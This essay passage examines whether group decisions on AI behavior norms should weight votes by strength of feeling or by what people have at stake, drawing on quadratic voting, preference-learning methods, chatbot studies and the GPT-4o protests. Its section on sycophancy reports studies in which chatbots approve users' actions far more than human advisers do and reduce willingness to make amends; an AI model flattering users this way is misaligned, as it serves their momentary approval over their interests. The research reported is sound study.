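Posner and Weyl introduce quadratic voting as a way to protect people's interests. They complain that majority rule gives too little weight to people "whose interests in a social outcome are stronger", and propose a rule that gives weight to intense preferences. They use the terms interests and preferences interchangeably throughout the article.

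Their main real-world example is Proposition 8, the 2008 ballot initiative that banned same-sex marriage in California. They first argue that the ban burdened gay and lesbian people who might want to marry more than it benefited its supporters, most of whom it did not directly affect. That argument is about stakes, but their calculation uses willingness to pay. Setting aside voters who would cancel each other out, they assume that 8% of voters would each pay $6,000 for the ban and about 4% would each pay $20,000 to stop it. If a vote has a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing the result, each supporter buys 3 votes and each opponent buys 10. For every 100 voters, that makes 24 votes for the ban and 40 against.

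The result depends on the assumption that the supporters care less. If they also felt strongly enough to pay $20,000 each, they would buy 10 votes each, and the ban would pass by 80 to 40. Its effect on the lives of the people who wanted to marry would be the same. Posner and Weyl expect people to feel more strongly about matters close to their everyday lives than about moral or ideological questions. If that is generally true, a rule based on intensity will usually protect people with high stakes too, but the design of the voting system can't guarantee it.

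### A test on four California propositions

Casella and Sanchez tested two rules of this kind on real political questions. In May 2016 they recruited 647 Californians through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The participants voted on four proposals that campaigners were preparing for that November's ballot: allowing bilingual classes in public schools, requiring police to report undocumented immigrants, making teachers wait longer for tenure, and requiring a public vote on large infrastructure projects. The participants then divided 100 points among the proposals to answer the question "How important is this issue to you?"

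About half of the participants also received a bonus vote to add to one proposal, a system called storable votes. The other half used a simplified form of quadratic voting. They could cast four votes with a weight of 1, three with a weight of 1.2, two with a weight of 1.5, or one with a weight of 2. They could cast only one vote on each proposal, so voting on fewer proposals gave them more influence on each but less in total. To give the choices some consequence, the researchers promised $250 to an organization working for any proposal that passed.

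Neither system changed the result on any of the four proposals. But one group of participants voting on four proposals gives little information about how often a system would change results, so Casella and Sanchez simulated 10,000 electorates for each system. They drew participants at random from their samples, with repeats, and used the participants' actual votes and three other models of how people might vote. On average, a minority won at least one proposal in 35% of the simulated electorates with storable votes and 30% with quadratic voting.

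The researchers judged these results by adding up the importance points of everyone on the winning side of each proposal. They scaled the total so that 0% is the expected result of deciding at random and 100% means the side with more points always wins. Storable votes averaged 85%, against 71% for majority voting in the same sample. In the second sample, quadratic voting averaged 98%, against 94% for majority voting, which left little room for improvement. Neither difference was statistically significant.

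Some minority victories also made things worse by this measure. When the simulations used participants' actual votes, 28% of the electorates with at least one minority victory under storable votes scored lower than they would have under majority voting, and the figure for quadratic voting was 36%. People also did not always vote as the theory recommends. About 40% of those using quadratic voting put everything into a single heavy vote, but only 24% should have, based on their own importance points.

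Casella and Sanchez call the score a measure of welfare, but what it measures depends on how people understood "important". The instructions distinguished importance from being for or against a proposal, but didn't specify why a proposal should matter. A parent might give bilingual education 70 points because their child needs those classes, and a voter without children might give it 70 points on principle. Someone else could give immigration 70 points because it is an important subject, while expecting the proposal to change little. All three scores would count equally toward welfare, although only the parent clearly has a large stake.

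The points also have the same limit as equal credits. Everyone had 100, so a person with strong feelings about all four proposals could give them no more points in total than someone who was almost indifferent. Casella and Sanchez acknowledge that the points show only relative intensity among these four proposals. Even that is uncertain, because about a quarter of the participants with a bonus vote did not use it on the proposal to which they had given the most points. They may have thought the vote would do more good elsewhere, or they may have answered one of the questions carelessly. The study gives reasonable evidence that the two systems can bring results closer to people's stated priorities, but it did not measure whether the results made their lives better.

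### How AI training models the strength of preferences

Developers who train models on human judgments face a similar problem, because annotators usually record only which of two answers they prefer. Many training methods infer the strength of a preference from how predictable the choice is. They score each answer and assume that an annotator picks the higher-scoring one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β × gap)), where the gap is the difference between the scores and β is how sensitive annotators are to it. With a gap of 1, annotators pick the higher-scoring answer 62% of the time if β is 0.5 and 95% of the time if β is 3. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate scoring model, normally uses the same β for every comparison.

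*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. In its example, annotators compare two answers about whether companies should use AI to screen job applicants, one stressing efficiency and the other fairness. Two people may pick the same answer with very different degrees of conviction, so MixDPO treats β as a random quantity. For each comparison, it averages the predicted chance of the annotator's choice over a distribution of β values. During training, it adjusts both the language model and the shape of that distribution.

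MixDPO helped most where people disagreed most. Imai and colleagues tested it on PRISM, a dataset of judgments from more than 1,500 people that includes controversial topics, and on a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, where the method found less variation in strength of preference. Another AI model compared each trained model's answers with those of a version that had not been trained on preferences. On PRISM, it preferred the trained model's answers 51% of the time with ordinary DPO, 62% with one version of MixDPO and 60% with a second. On the other dataset, the first version did worse than DPO, at 58% against 69%, and the second did better, at 72%.

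MixDPO estimates one range of strengths for the whole dataset and applies it to every comparison, without using any information about who made the choice, so it doesn't identify which annotators feel strongly. If patients and campaigners both labeled answers about dosing, the estimates might vary widely, but the method could not give the two groups separate strengths.

It is also unclear whether β measures caring at all. Whitfill and Slocum point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) that nearly everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one. Nearly everyone will also prefer accurate medical advice to dangerous advice. The two choices are equally predictable, so a method based on predictability treats the two improvements as equally large. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method using only A-or-B choices can always find the model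 people would most prefer, because such choices don't show how much one improvement matters compared with another.

Their solution is to ask labelers how much money each improvement would be worth. Five labelers did this for more than 25,000 pairs of answers, though they did not actually have to pay. A model trained on these amounts predicted further answers with an average squared error 56% lower than that of a model trained on the choices alone. So the amounts contained information about the strength of preferences that was missing from the choices.

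Before combining the labelers' answers, Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's amounts by how widely they vary. This stops someone who uses large numbers from dominating the data. It also means that if one labeler would pay ten times as much as another for every improvement, both end up with the same scores. That suits their purpose of estimating a single set of preferences, the developer's. If the labelers were people who had to live with the model's behavior, the rescaling would hide any difference in how much they cared overall.

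## How far strong feeling tracks what is at stake

Across the 100 people in the dosing example, stake and intensity are almost unrelated. Their correlation is about 0.07, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. If real people's feelings matched their stakes much more closely, weighting votes by either measure would usually give the same result, and a group could use whichever was easier to collect. Posner and Weyl expect feelings to match stakes at least somewhat.

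Researchers hardly ever measure how much people have at stake and how strongly they feel independently in the same people, which they would need to do to check whether the two go together. Most studies use a stand-in for stake, such as whether someone has lost their job or how lonely they feel after a month. Many also record which side people take rather than how strongly they feel about it.

### Self-interest and political opinions

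*Self-Interest vs. Symbolic Politics in Policy Attitudes and Presidential Voting* (Sears, Lau and colleagues, 1980) compared how well short-term self-interest and "symbolic attitudes" explained American voters' views on unemployment, national health insurance, law and order, and busing children to schools outside their neighborhoods to end racial segregation. Symbolic attitudes are longstanding outlooks such as party loyalty and liberal or conservative ideology. They mattered much more than the measures of self-interest, which had very little effect on people's policy preferences or votes. *Self-Interest, Symbolic Attitudes, and Support for Public Policy* (2009) reports the same pattern in election surveys from 1972 to 2004, for opinions on health insurance and on guaranteed jobs and incomes.

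These results mainly concern which side people take, not how strongly they feel. Suppose an insured person and an uninsured person both oppose national health insurance on principle. A survey of their positions will show no effect of self-interest, even if the uninsured person agonizes over the question and the insured person barely thinks about it. The measure of stake is also crude. Herek (1986) notes that critics accused Sears and colleagues of defining self-interest too narrowly, and a person's stake includes much more than short-term gains and losses.

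Some research on how much people care has found a clearer link with what they have at stake. In 1982 the psychologists John Sivacek and William Crano reported on Michigan students' reactions to a proposal to raise the drinking age to 21. Most students of all ages opposed it, but those young enough to be affected were much more willing to volunteer for a campaign against it.

Crano later argued that a vested interest makes people's attitudes more consistent with one another and with their behavior, citing data on white Americans' opposition to busing. *The impact of self-interest on attitudes* (1997), a comment, objects that the busing results are not very strong by normal standards and that surveys of ordinary citizens have rarely found significant effects of self-interest. A drinking age may be unusual in how obviously and how soon it affects people, and most norms on AI behavior have less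 obvious effects.

In *Origins of Attitude Importance* (1995), David Boninger, Jon Krosnick and Matthew Berent found evidence for three reasons people consider an attitude important: self-interest, identification with other people or groups, and a connection to their values. In the dosing example, a patient could care out of self-interest, a patient's sister because she identifies with the patient, and a campaigner because of their values. Strong feeling is therefore some evidence of a person's stake, but a score of 9 doesn't show where the feeling came from. When researchers measure self-interest by asking people how much an issue affects them, they learn only how much people think they have at stake.

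### How well people predict their own feelings

People can be wrong about how much an event will affect them. Research on affective forecasting compares how people expect to feel after an event with how they or others actually feel. In a 1998 study, Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and colleagues asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after getting or being denied tenure. The professors expected the decision to make a big difference to their happiness for several years. But academics who had been denied tenure a few years earlier were about as happy as those who had got it.

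The study compared two groups of academics, who may have differed in other ways. It also measured only happiness. A hedonist would conclude that the professors had less at stake than they thought, but on an objective-list theory, someone could lose a research career, become happy again and still be much worse off.

The main challenge to such findings is that the studies ask mismatched questions. Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that people asked to predict their feelings think about how they will feel about the event, but researchers later ask them how they feel in general. When Levine's team asked specifically about feelings toward an election result or an exam grade, both before and after, participants predicted the strength of those feelings accurately. Wilson and Gilbert replied in 2013 that people also overestimate the strength of their feelings in studies without this mismatch.

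Even if Levine and colleagues are right, the mismatch could matter in a vote. Someone deciding how hard to fight over a norm is thinking about that norm, so they may correctly predict how angry losing would make them but overestimate how much that anger would affect their daily life.

People also sometimes underestimate how much something will help them. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants talked every day for a week to a companion chatbot, a product meant to act like a friend or partner. They felt less lonely after each session, and they had expected it to help less than it did. But loneliness also fell over the week in the control group, and the chatbot group was significantly less lonely than the control group on only four of the seven days.

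### Large stakes and weak feelings

Someone can have a great deal at stake and feel little about it. One explanation is adaptive preference. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster examines how people stop wanting what they can't have without being aware of the process. The title refers to the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they must be sour. Deliberately lowering one's ambitions is different, because the person knows what they are giving up.

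The economist Amartya Sen argued that poverty and discrimination can keep people from feeling strongly about their own deprivation. He cited a health survey conducted in Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Among widowers, 48.5% said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows. Widows were an especially deprived group, so Sen doubted that they were so much healthier. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes women in Andhra Pradesh who were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but apparently felt no anger about it. After a government program encouraged them to think about their situation, they began to demand water, electricity and health visits.

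Neither case proves that the women's desires had adapted. The economist Bina Agarwal has argued that women who seem to accept their position may understand their interests and keep quiet because complaining is risky. In that case their feelings are strong, but the survey didn't measure them. This matters when designing a vote, because a secret ballot would help people who are afraid to speak but not people who have stopped wanting anything better.

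The patients in the dosing example have an intensity of 3, perhaps because years without a specialist taught them to expect little. But they might also never have heard of the norm, or have thought about it carefully and decided they don't much mind. Their score would be the same in each case, so a weak preference isn't enough to show that someone has adapted. Whether a group may discount such preferences is a separate question about paternalism.

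Speakers of a language that AI assistants handle badly may be in a similar position to the women in Nussbaum's example. If they have never used a good assistant, they may give low ratings to norms that could help them a lot. Surveys of current users would miss many of them.

### How users rate flattery and what it does to them

Researchers have run experiments on flattering chatbots to look for the reverse problem, where people like something that is bad for them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 models, on average, approved of users' reported or planned actions 49% more often than human advisers did. It also reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, two of which appeared in an earlier version of the paper (2025).

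In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had randomly assigned them to a version that treated their actions as reasonable and justified or to one that treated their actions as unreasonable and unjustified. Afterwards, the people who had talked to the flattering version:

- rated its answers 9% higher in quality
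- were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions
- rated themselves as 25% more in the right
- were 10% less willing to apologize or do anything else to repair the relationship.

The other two experiments used imaginary conflicts in which an online crowd had judged the person to be in the wrong. Flattery reduced willingness to make amends by 28% in one and 21% in the other. When participants wrote a letter to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read a critical answer apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. Cheng and colleagues found that participants in the live experiment often called their chatbot "objective" or "fair", and did so about equally often whether it was flattering or critical.

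If making amends would have been good for these people, they gave higher ratings to the answers that served them worse. The live experiment can't establish that it would have been, because nobody checked who was in the wrong in the real conflicts, and some participants may have had nothing to apologize for. Cheng and colleagues also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so part of the difference could come from criticism making people doubt themselves. They measured intentions after a single conversation, not whether anyone apologized or kept a friend.

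*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) filled two of these gaps by adding a neutral chatbot and following people for longer. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to discuss personal problems with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot over three weeks, or to use no chatbot. Those given the flattering chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those given the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. The flattering chatbot seems to have made those interactions less satisfying by comparison, because it made participants feel almost as well understood as the people in their lives did.

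In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% preferred to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say it had given the most useful advice.

A drop of 0.19 points is small, and the researchers deliberately chose topics where uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The people who chose between styles were also not those whose social lives the researchers tracked, so Ibrahim and colleagues can't say whether the people who most enjoy flattery also lose most from it. The two sets of experiments do show that ratings collected right after a conversation can favor a style with drawbacks the ratings don't capture. Developers who train models on such ratings, or survey users about a norm on flattery, could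 run into this problem.

### Wanting a chatbot more while liking it less

Loneliness is a better indicator of what a person has at stake than their rating of an answer, since most theories of well-being count loneliness as bad for a person, directly or through its effects. The simplest way to study how chatbots affect loneliness is to compare heavy and light users. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who used it for longer were lonelier at the end, socialized less and were more emotionally dependent on it. But the researchers randomized only the type of chatbot and the topic. Participants chose how long to use it, so the result may simply reflect lonely people talking to chatbots more. The study also had no group without a chatbot.

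A smaller experiment did have a control group. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who talked to a companion chatbot every day for three weeks with people who played word games. It found no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships, although the chatbot users reported a stronger desire to connect with others after one and two weeks. According to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the experiment had 183 participants, and a follow-up four weeks later found that the word games had been more habit-forming than the chatbot. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction.

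Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing the gap directly, in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted an open model's internal signals to produce five versions, from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. Then they randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They distinguished between "liking", how enjoyable people found the conversations, and "wanting", how much people felt drawn to continue them.

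Across the whole experiment, 23% of participants came to want their AI more while liking it less. On a 100-point scale, participants found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Yet those with warm versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and about 6 points more interested in having an AI companion in future. The warm versions had no measurable benefit for emotional or social health compared with the cold ones.

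Here wanting measures how strongly people feel, and health stands in for what they have at stake. Wanting rose without a corresponding gain in health. An average effect of zero could still hide benefits to some people and harm to others. Kirk and colleagues also studied a cross-section of the population, most of whom had not gone looking for a companion. And sadness at losing a chatbot is itself bad for a person, so becoming attached gives people a new stake in keeping the chatbot, even if it has done nothing else for them.

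In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation more in the two-week group, a small difference that remained two weeks after the break. That group also saw more people in person, but their working hours, mood and general well-being did not change significantly.

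Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help instead during the break. People who had had an account for longer benefited more from the break. Daily use, which may indicate how much someone values an assistant, did not predict who benefited more.

The experiment excluded anyone who wanted more than $40 a week to give up AI. This limits what follows from the results, because it left out the users with the strongest preferences, some of whom may depend on an assistant in ways the participants didn't. Also, 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for this difference and got similar results.

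### The protests over GPT-4o

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT for more than a year. OpenAI removed it when launching GPT-5 in August 2025, but users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o and the company brought it back within days. In February 2026 OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT with about two weeks' notice, and the protests grew larger.

The people who posted felt strongly. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts from nine days in August 2025. One user wrote, "I am in full grief mode today." About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. Both figures include the 6% that did both. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares reactions in different countries, includes a Japanese user who "cried all morning" and an English-speaking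 one who only found the new model's performance uneven.

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from a longer period, August 2025 to March 2026. An AI model sorted them into categories Wu had defined. About 23,000 posts gave a clear reason for keeping GPT-4o, and a post could fall into two categories.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
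|---|---|
| Trust and a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of its answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personalized help and a shared history of work | 11% |

Several of these reasons describe a large stake, if the posts are accurate. Lai quotes one person who said GPT-4o had "saved me from anxiety and depression". Another person Lai quotes used it as a creative partner and described losing it without notice as "a huge blow to business". Losing a source of emotional support or income is a serious setback on almost any theory of well-being. OpenAI later acknowledged that some users had needed more time to move their uses to another model.

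How much the protesters had at stake, though, depends partly on how different the new models were from GPT-4o. Many called them "cold" or "robotic". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of successive GPT models, disputes this and suggests interpreting the protests as grief over an attachment rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. But a new model can score as high on empathy and still be worse for someone who spent months learning to work with the old one. Grief is also a real harm, even if the new model was just as good.

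The experiments suggest that the protesters' feelings may have exceeded their stakes. Kirk and colleagues found that people can become attached to a chatbot without any measurable benefit to their health, and Zhao and colleagues found that users became slightly less lonely without AI. Neither finding applies easily to the protesters. Kirk's participants talked to an assigned model for a month, while some protesters had chosen GPT-4o and used it for over a year. Zhao's participants had agreed to stop for $40 a week, which presumably few of the people grieving for GPT-4o would have done. Zhao's participants also gave up all AI assistants, whereas the protesters could switch to another.

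Some of the anger was about how OpenAI made the change. In Lai's sample, 31% of posts that explicitly described losing a choice also used the language of rights or consent, compared with 15% of other posts. The figure was 52% for posts with the most coercive wording, such as "forced" or "imposed", but there were just 31 of these, so the result is only suggestive. Lai connects this with reactance, people's tendency to resist when they feel that someone is restricting their freedom. Reactance could make people want GPT-4o more just because OpenAI had taken it away. People may also have a real interest in controlling the tools they rely on, in which case losing the choice adds to their stake as well as their anger.

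Posts are also a poor guide to how many users felt this way. Lai's came from only 381 accounts, and Wu's came from 6,270 accounts that averaged about ten posts each. Counting posts weights people by intensity, because someone who posts fifty times counts fifty times. People also write for an audience, and Lai warns that they may exaggerate their grief or outrage. A user who depended on GPT-4o to write business letters in a second language may have had as much at stake as anyone but never heard of the hashtag.

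Some of the GPT-4o users who protested probably had both a large stake and strong feelings, while others probably had mainly strong feelings. The evidence for strong feelings is much better, because the posts express them directly, while the evidence for large stakes is mostly the protesters' own testimony. Estimating how many were in each group would require measurements of users' health, work and relationships from before February 2026 and again several months later, including users who never protested.

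## Should voice follow strength of feeling?

Some people who protested over GPT-4o may have felt strongly about it while having little at stake. There are three main arguments for giving people like them extra voice anyway. The welfare argument is that outcomes are better when they satisfy more preference in total. The authority argument is that each person is the proper judge of what matters in their own life. The stability argument is that people with intense preferences will resist if a group keeps overriding them.

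### Satisfying more preference in total

In the park example from Posner and Weyl, a majority blocks a park worth $1,000,000 to its supporters in order to avoid losses of $22,000. Most people would probably say that majority rule gets this case wrong. To get from there to weighting votes by intensity, we need four premises:

1. An outcome is better the more it satisfies people's preferences in total, with stronger preferences counting for more.
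2. A group can measure everyone's preferences on a common scale.
3. Weighting votes by those measurements usually leads to the outcome that satisfies more preference.
4. A group should use the voting rule that usually leads to better outcomes.

Majority rule isn't made fair over time by everyone taking a turn at losing if it keeps choosing projects whose losses exceed their gains. Posner and Weyl give the example of a series of projects that each bring two people a gain of 100 and a third person a loss of 300. If three people rotate through these roles, after three projects each has gained 100 twice and lost 300 once, and so is 100 worse off.

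This answer is convincing if the numbers stand for how well people's lives go, but the welfare argument is about preferences. In the dosing example, No wins when votes are weighted by intensity, so the argument favors the campaigners. That is the better outcome if satisfying any desire is good for the person who has it. But someone who wants the best outcome and thinks desires about strangers' conversations don't count should weight votes by stake, and then Yes wins. Intensity would then matter only as evidence of stakes, and in this example it is very poor evidence.

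### Expensive tastes and the utility monster

Even if satisfying preferences is good in itself, it may be unfair to make other people sacrifice for a preference that someone chose to develop. In *What is Equality?* (1981), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagines a wealthy man with several children, one of whom is blind and another a playboy with expensive tastes. To leave them all with equal welfare, the father might have to give the playboy extra money to pay for those tastes. Dworkin concludes that justice requires equal resources, not equal welfare.

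Dworkin was arguing against the goal of equal welfare rather than the greatest total welfare. If the playboy needs champagne to get the pleasure his sister gets from beer, a father who wanted the greatest total would leave more money to her. In a vote, though, aiming for the greatest total can also reward an expensive taste if it is strong. Suppose ten people share an assistant, and nine slightly enjoy its jokes, with an intensity of 1 each. The tenth used to find the jokes mildly annoying but, after a year of complaining about them online, dislikes them with an intensity of 10. If votes are weighted by intensity, the tenth person now wins by 10 to 9.

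A defender of the welfare argument can reply that the annoyance is real, however it came about. As a compromise, some egalitarians would discount tastes that people deliberately cultivated but not those they are merely unlucky to have. That seems fair, but a ballot doesn't show how anyone came by their preference. A defender could also argue that rewarding people for working themselves up would, in the long run, leave everyone harder to satisfy. A defender who argues this still aims to satisfy preferences but no longer counts every preference at full strength.

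In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick raised a more extreme problem by imagining "utility monsters" who gain enormously more from any sacrifice than other people lose by making it. If only the total matters, everyone should give up everything for the monsters. In the dosing example, a single campaigner with an intensity of 232 would outweigh the other 99 people combined.

Derek Parfit replied in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that Nozick's monster is "a deep impossibility". To outweigh billions of people, its life would have to be millions of times better than theirs, which nobody can really imagine. This reply is less reassuring for a vote among 100 people, where an intensity of 232 is only about 26 times that of the other campaigners. A fanatic might plausibly care that much more than they do. A group can protect itself by capping the scale, as OpenAI's survey did by limiting ratings to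 between -10 and 10, but a cap also understates the preferences of anyone who really cares more than the scale allows.

*Negative Utility Monsters* replies differently, by changing the story so that the monster starts out in massive suffering. It suggests that our intuitions may then reverse, since many people would make large sacrifices to relieve extreme agony. I think this strengthens the patients' case in the dosing example more than the campaigners', because it changes how badly the monster's life is going, not how strongly it wants anything.

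### When votes cost money

Posner and Weyl's version of quadratic voting measures strength of feeling in dollars, and a dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. Let u be how much a proposal matters to someone, and b how much one more dollar matters to them. The most they would pay to get their way is u/b dollars, because at that price they would lose as much as they gain. People therefore buy votes in proportion to u/b, not u. If two people care equally but a dollar matters a tenth as much to one of them, that person buys ten times as many votes.

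As a result, paid quadratic voting can do worse than majority rule when rich and poor people want different things. Suppose 80 tenants and 20 landlords vote on whether an assistant may help tenants contest evictions. A Yes would benefit each tenant by 2 units and harm each landlord by 4, for a total gain of 160 and a total loss of 80. An extra $100 is worth 10 units to a tenant but 1 to a landlord. Each tenant would therefore pay up to $20 for a Yes, and each landlord up to $400 for a No. If everyone thinks a vote has a 1 in 100 chance of deciding the result, each tenant buys a tenth of a vote and each landlord buys two. No wins by 40 votes to 8, although majority rule would have chosen Yes, the better outcome.

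Majority rule isn't always the better of the two, as we can see by changing how much each tenant gains:

| Gain to each tenant | Better outcome | Majority rule | Paid quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No | Yes | No |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 12 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Majority rule produces the worse outcome when each tenant gains less than 1 unit, and paid quadratic voting does so when each gains between 1 and 10. If rich and poor people were divided over the norm in the same way, wealth would inflate both sides' votes equally and paid quadratic voting would produce the better outcome.

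Posner and Weyl reply that rich people are often on both sides of an issue and already buy influence through lobbying and campaign spending. They add that outvoting a thousand people who buy one vote each would cost a single rich person over $1 million, and that the rich couldn't vote themselves other people's money. If a proposal took $1 from everyone in the poorer half of the population and gave $50 to everyone in the top 1%, each rich person would spend at most $49, which buys seven votes. The poorer half could defeat it by each spending 25 cents on half a vote. But most norms on AI behavior give people something other than money, so this protection wouldn't help the tenants.

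Posner and Weyl also point out that everyone gets an equal share of the money spent on votes. In the eviction example, that comes to about 81 cents each, while each tenant has lost something worth $20 to them. They also suggest charging people a share of their income, which would do more. If landlords had to pay ten times as much as tenants for the same number of votes, they would buy a fifth of a vote each, and Yes would win by 8 to 4. But setting these prices correctly requires deciding how much a dollar matters to people at each level of wealth, which is partly a moral judgment.

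The same problem could affect AI training if developers asked a varied public how much they would pay for better answers. Rescaling each person's amounts, as Whitfill and Slocum do, would remove most of the effect of wealth, but it would also remove any difference in how much people care overall.

### Each person as the judge of their own life

The welfare argument is about how much preference gets satisfied, while the authority argument is about respecting a strong preference as a judgment. If people are the proper judges of what matters in their own lives, and the strength of their preferences expresses that judgment, then a group that gives desperate and mild preferences equal weight seems to ignore their judgment.

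The argument has a gap, because authority over one's own life doesn't include authority to compare it with someone else's. A patient can decide that health matters twice as much to them as work. But if the patient says that dosing advice matters more to them than to a campaigner, they are making a claim about two people's lives, and neither of them is the authority on both. So the argument supports letting people divide an equal allowance of influence among their own concerns, but not giving a larger allowance to people who care more overall.

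It also covers only a person's own life. The campaigners are the authorities on whether to spend their evenings campaigning, but the norm decides what patients can learn about their own medicine, so the campaigners' convictions about other people's good would need a different defense. The patients are clearly authorities on how to weigh their own pain against risk, but not on what effects the rule will have.

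In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that even the most ordinary person knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. On this version of the argument, a group should listen to people because they are usually right about their own lives. Mill later proposed extra votes for the better educated, not for people who care more.

The studies of flattering chatbots and tenure decisions suggest that people misjudge what is good for them and how much it will affect them. That doesn't refute Mill, who claimed only that others would usually do worse. But giving stronger preferences more weight requires people to know both which option is better for them and roughly how much better it is, and to prefer it more strongly when the difference is larger.

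Voters sometimes need to know facts that aren't about their own lives. A pharmacist, for example, may know more than either the patients or the campaigners about how often an assistant gives a dangerous dose. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a paper on AI agents and blockchains, describes a finding by Benhaim and colleagues that when voters share a goal but some know more than others about a proposal's quality, the rising price of votes can lead the better-informed voters to abstain. Quadratic voting can then do worse than a system in which each vote costs the same. If everyone in the dosing example only wanted patients to be safe, the group would need to find out who had the best information, and strength of feeling would be a poor guide to that.

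### Resistance from people who keep losing

The stability argument works only if people with intense preferences resist when they keep losing, their resistance does serious damage, and extra votes would prevent it without causing worse problems. It doesn't depend on a theory of well-being or on who knows best. As Kendall and Carey complained about Dahl, this kind of reason shows why it might be prudent for a majority to give way, but doesn't show that the minority deserves to win.

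Posner and Weyl mention liberal groups in Egypt who complained of a tyranny of the majority under President Mohamed Morsi and eventually repudiated democracy because its institutions did not protect them. Minorities in Turkey and Russia also protested, but without success. These cases suggest that the consequences depend on how much power the losers have. They don't show that strong feelings alone lead to resistance, because these groups also had a great deal at stake.

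That is a problem for the argument in the dosing example. If the campaigners lose, they can petition, lobby or organize a boycott. The patients would probably go without the advice. So the argument favors the campaigners, but it would favor them just as much if they only pretended to care, as long as they could still organize the boycott. It would also favor the patients if they formed a well-run association, even if they cared no more than before.

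Resistance to a company's norms is usually less dangerous than resistance to a state. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back after the first protests, then retired it six months later despite larger ones. Unhappy users can often switch to another assistant, which costs the company money but doesn't threaten public order. People whose doctor or employer chose the assistant for them can't leave so easily. Still, a company might calm them more easily by giving longer notice, explaining its decision or letting them keep an older setting than by giving them more say.

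### Whether rewarding intensity encourages it

The economist Tyler Cowen argues that extra votes could make the problem worse. In *My thoughts on quadratic voting and politics as education* (Marginal Revolution, 2015), a response to a paper by Steven Lalley and Weyl, Cowen praises quadratic voting as a new idea. But he doubts that politics should aim to turn people's current preferences into outcomes, and would rather it encourage better preferences and a lasting consensus. Cowen supports same-sex marriage, Lalley and Weyl's opening example, but is "more fearful of the intense preferences of minorities than not", and asks whether they would ever have opened with the anti-abortion movement instead. He argues that if such groups could buy their way to power, they would find it easier to recruit members and raise money. He would prefer a system that rewards groups for persuading others.

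Posner, in *Tyler Cowen on quadratic voting*, replies that shutting out intense minorities is more disruptive. They turn to civil disobedience, strikes and boycotts because they can get their way only by making life miserable for the majority. Under quadratic voting, they would still have a reason to persuade people, since extra votes quickly become expensive. On whether the system would make moderate people extreme, Posner says there are no good theories about how preferences change. People who always lose might drop their views, but they are just as likely to give up on a political system that ignores them.

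Neither of them offers evidence about how voting rules change preferences, so the disagreement remains unresolved. Posner's point about persuasion is stronger when people pay for votes than when they rate how much they care, because they can exaggerate a rating for free.

Cowen's worry is more serious for AI in one respect, because a company can influence how strongly people feel about its product. Kirk and colleagues found that people assigned to warm chatbots became more interested in having an AI companion, with no measurable benefit to their emotional or social health. If users' votes on a norm about companionship were weighted by strength of feeling, a company could gain support for a warm chatbot by first getting people attached to one. Giving every vote equal weight would reduce this risk but not remove it, since attachment can also change which side people take.

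### Voting on AI norms without money

Giving everyone the same number of credits removes the direct advantage of wealth. It also fits the authority argument, because people set their own priorities within an equal share. Dworkin's account of equal resources has a similar structure. In a companion article, he imagines shipwreck survivors bidding for an island's resources with equal numbers of clamshells. Someone with an expensive taste can bid heavily for it, but has less left for everything else. The person who hates an assistant's jokes could likewise spend all their credits opposing them and give up their influence on other norms.

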